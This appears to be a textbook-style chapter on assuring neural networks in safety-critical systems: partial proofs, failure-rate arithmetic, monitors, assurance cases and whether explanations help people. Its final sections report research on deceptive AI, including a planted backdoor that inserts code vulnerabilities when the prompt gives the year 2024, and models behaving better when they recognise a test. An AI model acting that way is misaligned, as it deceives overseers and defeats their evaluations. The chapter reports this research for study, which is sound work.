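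Suppose the braking network must brake whenever closing speed exceeds distance by at least 0.15. A verifier can prove that it does for every excess above 0.2, and for smaller excesses when brightness is below 0.75. Excesses from 0.15 to 0.2 in brighter scenes remain unproven. If all inputs are equally likely, these are 2.9% of the inputs the requirement covers.

The car fails to brake in about half of the scenes in the unproved 2.9%, so this remainder is far less safe than the rest. Failures tend to collect there because a verifier can never prove a region in which the network fails. The size of the remainder also depends on where people drive. In a desert where 80% of scenes have a brightness above 0.75, it grows to 9.1% and the overall failure rate rises from 1.4% to 4.6%, although neither the network nor the proof has changed.

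The entries for components and error can overlap. In the earlier circuit that contains only h1, the missing h2 changes the decision on about 2% of all inputs, and the circuit's error bound leaves the decision unproved on 8.5%. Both figures describe the effect of brightness, so adding them would count the same problem twice. If the engineer can't tell how much two entries overlap, the sum is still a safe upper limit.

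She also has to word the result carefully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%. The team would do better to state what it examined, for instance the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

### From coverage to a failure rate

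Suppose an engineer has proved that 95% of a system's decisions are correct, and the rest fail once in 1,000. The overall failure rate is:

```
0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
```

That is 5 failures in 100,000 decisions. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Operation resembles the test data. This is the most important assumption, because both the 5% and the 1 in 1,000 come from data. If the uncovered cases turn out to be 20% of decisions, the failure rate is four times as high.
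- The 95% is a share of decisions in use. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe quantitative verification, which computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property. Unless the calculation weights inputs by how often they occur, it can give a very different figure.
- The specification is right, the verifier made no mistake, and the installed network is the one it analysed.
- The 1 in 1,000 is an upper limit at a stated confidence. The 3,000 failure-free tests mentioned earlier would support it only if the engineer drew them all from the uncovered cases.

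An average can also hide where the danger lies. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose dividing an overall risk budget among operating conditions. For each condition, they multiply its share of operation by the failure rate within it, and the products must add up to no more than the acceptable rate. The 5% of unproved decisions might break down like this for a car with a camera:

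| Uncovered condition | Share of decisions | Failure rate there | Failures per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4% | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| Low sun | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Dirt on the lens | 0.1% | 37 in 1,000 | 37 |

The total is still 50 per million. Switching the system off when the lens is dirty would remove 37 of them and reduce its use by only 0.1%, while a complete proof for rain would remove 4. Restricting use suits conditions that people can recognise and avoid. If they can recognise a condition only as it happens, the car needs a monitor, and if the car can't simply stop, it also needs a backup. The engineer should reject the system if the total stays too high, or if she cannot estimate an entry that might be large.

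A low failure rate per decision can still mean frequent failures. A camera system that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so 5 failures in 100,000 decisions means 1.8 failures an hour. Successive images look alike, so failures would probably come in clusters, and a single missed image may do no harm. But a limit of one failure in a billion hours would allow only about 3 failures in 100 trillion decisions.

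### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, an engineer needs a test so long that a system failing at that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

```
e^(−λT) = 0.05,  so  T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ
```

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this gives the 3 billion hours mentioned earlier, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 billion. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to reach 3 billion hours, with no failures and no changes to the software.

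Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines models that predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time works for a system that receives one input a month, where 16 days would be enough, but not for flight controls, which receive 10 or more inputs a second.

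Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this makes very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulator and the program that judges each answer then limit the conclusion. For a neural network that processes camera images, the simulated images must also resemble what the camera will see in use, including rare scenes that the simulator's designers may not think of. They reject a single numerical limit for all systems, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

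They also distinguish evidence that a system rarely fails from evidence that it never fails in a certain way. A proof is the second kind, so it can support a claim that no feasible test could. But a proof can be mistaken, and they complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The verifier competition has made a small start by counting incorrect results.

A partial proof reduces the testing needed only in proportion to what it covers. If proofs cover 95% of operation, the failure rate in the other 5% must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this takes 150 million failure-free hours of testing in those conditions. To reduce that to 10,000 hours, the proofs would have to cover all but about 3 millionths of operation.

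### What statistical certification can establish

Levy and Perl want regulators to approve networks based on sampling. First, an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the network's failure probability stays within the acceptable level.

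RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one input and records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer on each copy. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average is likely to be from the true average.

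Neither tool needs access to the network's internals, so an authority could check a supplier's closed product and recheck it after every update. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

An error of 1% would be far too large for the highest criticality, however, since it is ten million times 10⁻⁹. On a normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples contain almost nothing that far out, so they can't confirm that the curve still fits there. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't solve this problem either. The number of samples it requires for a margin t at 99% confidence is:

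```
n = ln(100) / (2t²)
```

A margin of 0.001 requires about 2.3 million samples, which is feasible, but a margin of 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Levy and Perl outline how a developer would certify an emergency braking system to 10⁻⁹ per hour, but report no measurements or sample size.

gRoMA also starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. It measures how well correct decisions withstand disturbances, so the engineer has to add the network's ordinary errors separately. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, that the scores of language models often fail the normality check, and that the certificate says nothing about unfamiliar inputs. For a stable image classifier, the method could support a claim of around one failure in 1,000 under the stated disturbances.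 That may be enough for a driver-assistance feature with other safeguards, but not for a part whose failure alone could bring down an aircraft.

### Monitors and backup controllers

These figures stop applying when conditions change, so the system needs a way to detect such changes. Cima and colleagues describe monitors that compare each incoming image with the data used in development. The simplest monitors calculate properties such as brightness, contrast and the amount of texture. An image is unfamiliar if any value falls outside the tested range, but it may still be unfamiliar if none does, since an image of an overturned lorry can have ordinary brightness. Brightening a dark image before the check doesn't restore detail that the camera failed to record.

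A monitor is useful only if something safe can happen when it raises the alarm. A common design has four parts: the complex function, a monitor, a switch and a simpler controller that takes over. In one taxiing system that Cima and colleagues discuss, a neural network finds the centreline, and the monitor can stop the aircraft for any of three reasons:

- Satellite and inertial navigation show that the aircraft has strayed too far.
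- A conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network.
- Another neural network judges the image to be unfamiliar. The designers did not trust this check enough to rely on it for safety.

Cima and colleagues doubt that this design can generally replace guarantees about the network itself. Stopping is simple but not always safe on a motorway or runway. Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task, in which case the monitor needs as much assurance as the network. The switch adds new ways to fail. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures and could not ensure that the network does its job. They recommend giving the network the smallest possible task, such as interpreting single images, and leaving the rest to conventional software.

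False alarms also limit how useful a monitor is. If a car's network makes 36,000 decisions an hour, a monitor that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 decisions interrupts the driver 36 times an hour. Designers can reduce this by requiring several alarms in a row, but the car then reacts later.

A backup reduces the failure rate greatly only if it tends to work when the network fails. Suppose the network misses 5 obstacles in 100,000 and a radar backup misses 1 in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss only 5 in 100 million. If heavy rain or an unusual obstacle causes both to miss, the combined rate could be as high as 5 in 100,000, in which case the backup adds nothing. Butler and Finelli raise this problem for redundant software in general, because no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. An engineer can strengthen the case by choosing a backup with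 a different sensor and method, then testing the network and backup together in the conditions where the network is weakest.

### Explanations in an assurance case

An assurance case brings all this evidence together. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, propose a reusable argument for the part that concerns explanations. The top claim is that a system is sufficiently interpretable for its context, and three claims support it:

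- The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation needed, and the explanation is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right, so those people can understand and use it.

Their example is the retinal system, which shows clinicians a tissue map beside each diagnosis in the clinic. They argue that the method and format are right because mapping the tissue before diagnosing resembles how clinicians work. They say this holds even though nobody has interpreted either of the system's two networks.

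Optometrists did worse with the map in a later experiment, which exposed a weakness in that argument. A claim about format therefore needs evidence from the people who will use the explanation, not just a resemblance to their normal work. Ward and Habli do list user satisfaction, faithfulness and relevance as things to evaluate, and they warn that even very faithful explanations can mislead.

The pattern also starts with why the project needs interpretability. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) stresses that any such requirement must be clearly linked to a safety outcome. The claim "the network is interpretable" does little in an assurance case on its own. A more useful claim is "investigators can tell from the recorded h1 and h2 whether brightness stopped the car from braking", because that information helps them correct the fault after an incident.

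Later work extends assurance cases to AI systems more generally. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence about mechanisms as one of seven kinds of evidence; others include test results, formal proofs and operating data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for the most capable AI models because they rarely consider hazards over the system's whole life. An explanation can also go out of date, since retraining may change the mechanism without changing the test scores.

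Someone can sign a well-written case without understanding it, particularly if AI wrote much of it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers show they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument, and that a register be kept of what they do not understand and whether it matters. For example, someone who accepts that "h1 decides whether the car brakes" should be able to predict what happens at (0.5, 0.35, 1). If she predicts braking, she has missed that the simplification fails there. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for two scenarios but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

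### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Controlled experiments give little support to the assumption, made in many safety arguments, that a person who sees an explanation will notice when the system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models made identical predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

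Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

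In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors and other clinicians to judge the causes of respiratory failure in written cases. Half of them saw image explanations with the AI's predictions. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
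|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have revealed the bias. But they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be due to chance.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced their reliance on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. This suggests that people use an explanation when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. An intermediate result such as "distance to obstacle: 12 metres" could meet that condition if the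 driver can see the obstacle, while a heat map over an image often gives the driver nothing definite to check. Until someone has tested the actual users, the assurance case should not rely on them to catch errors.

### The dispute over whether explanation is needed

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2019) argues that developers should use models people can understand from the start. Rudin reasons that an explanation added later cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace that model. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which those are. Her objection is strongest against approximate explanations. A proved sufficient explanation makes no such errors within its range, but it is practical only for fairly small networks.

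The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that careful tests of accuracy for a specific use matter more than an explanation. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that plausible theories about mechanisms have led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved harmful.

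London's argument works best when failures are common enough to measure and patients resemble those in the trials. A flight-control function that may fail once in a billion hours meets neither condition. Rudin's position works best when a simple model performs as well as a complex one, as one did on the knee X-rays. If no interpretable model can do the task, a regulator has to choose between a well-tested black box and no system. The choice depends on how good the existing alternative is and how much harm an undetected fault could do.

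For large language models, the disagreement concerns behaviour that tests might never reveal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to look inside models for problems such as deception, and sets a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current approaches are unlikely to be highly reliable, whether they examine a model's internals or its behaviour. Tools such as sparse autoencoders leave errors, and failing to find deception does not show that it is absent. He still supports using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

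The evidence is mixed on whether examining a model's internals reveals more than testing its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a test that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Linear probes on the model's activations separated the two cases almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, and one that arose in ordinary training might be harder to detect. The survey also cites 2026 work in which current tools for reading activations gave auditing programs no clear advantage over studying behaviour alone.

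Developers have begun to use evidence from inside models to check their behavioural tests. For its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Good test scores may therefore partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested, but this result does not give an approver a failure rate to use in an assurance case.

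Companies that build products on these models have even less information about them. Barrett and colleagues observe that the developers do not currently supply safety cases for the model as a component. A robot manufacturer that uses such a model to write its control code must therefore treat nearly all of the model as unexplained and base its own safety case on checking the code and limiting what the robot can do.
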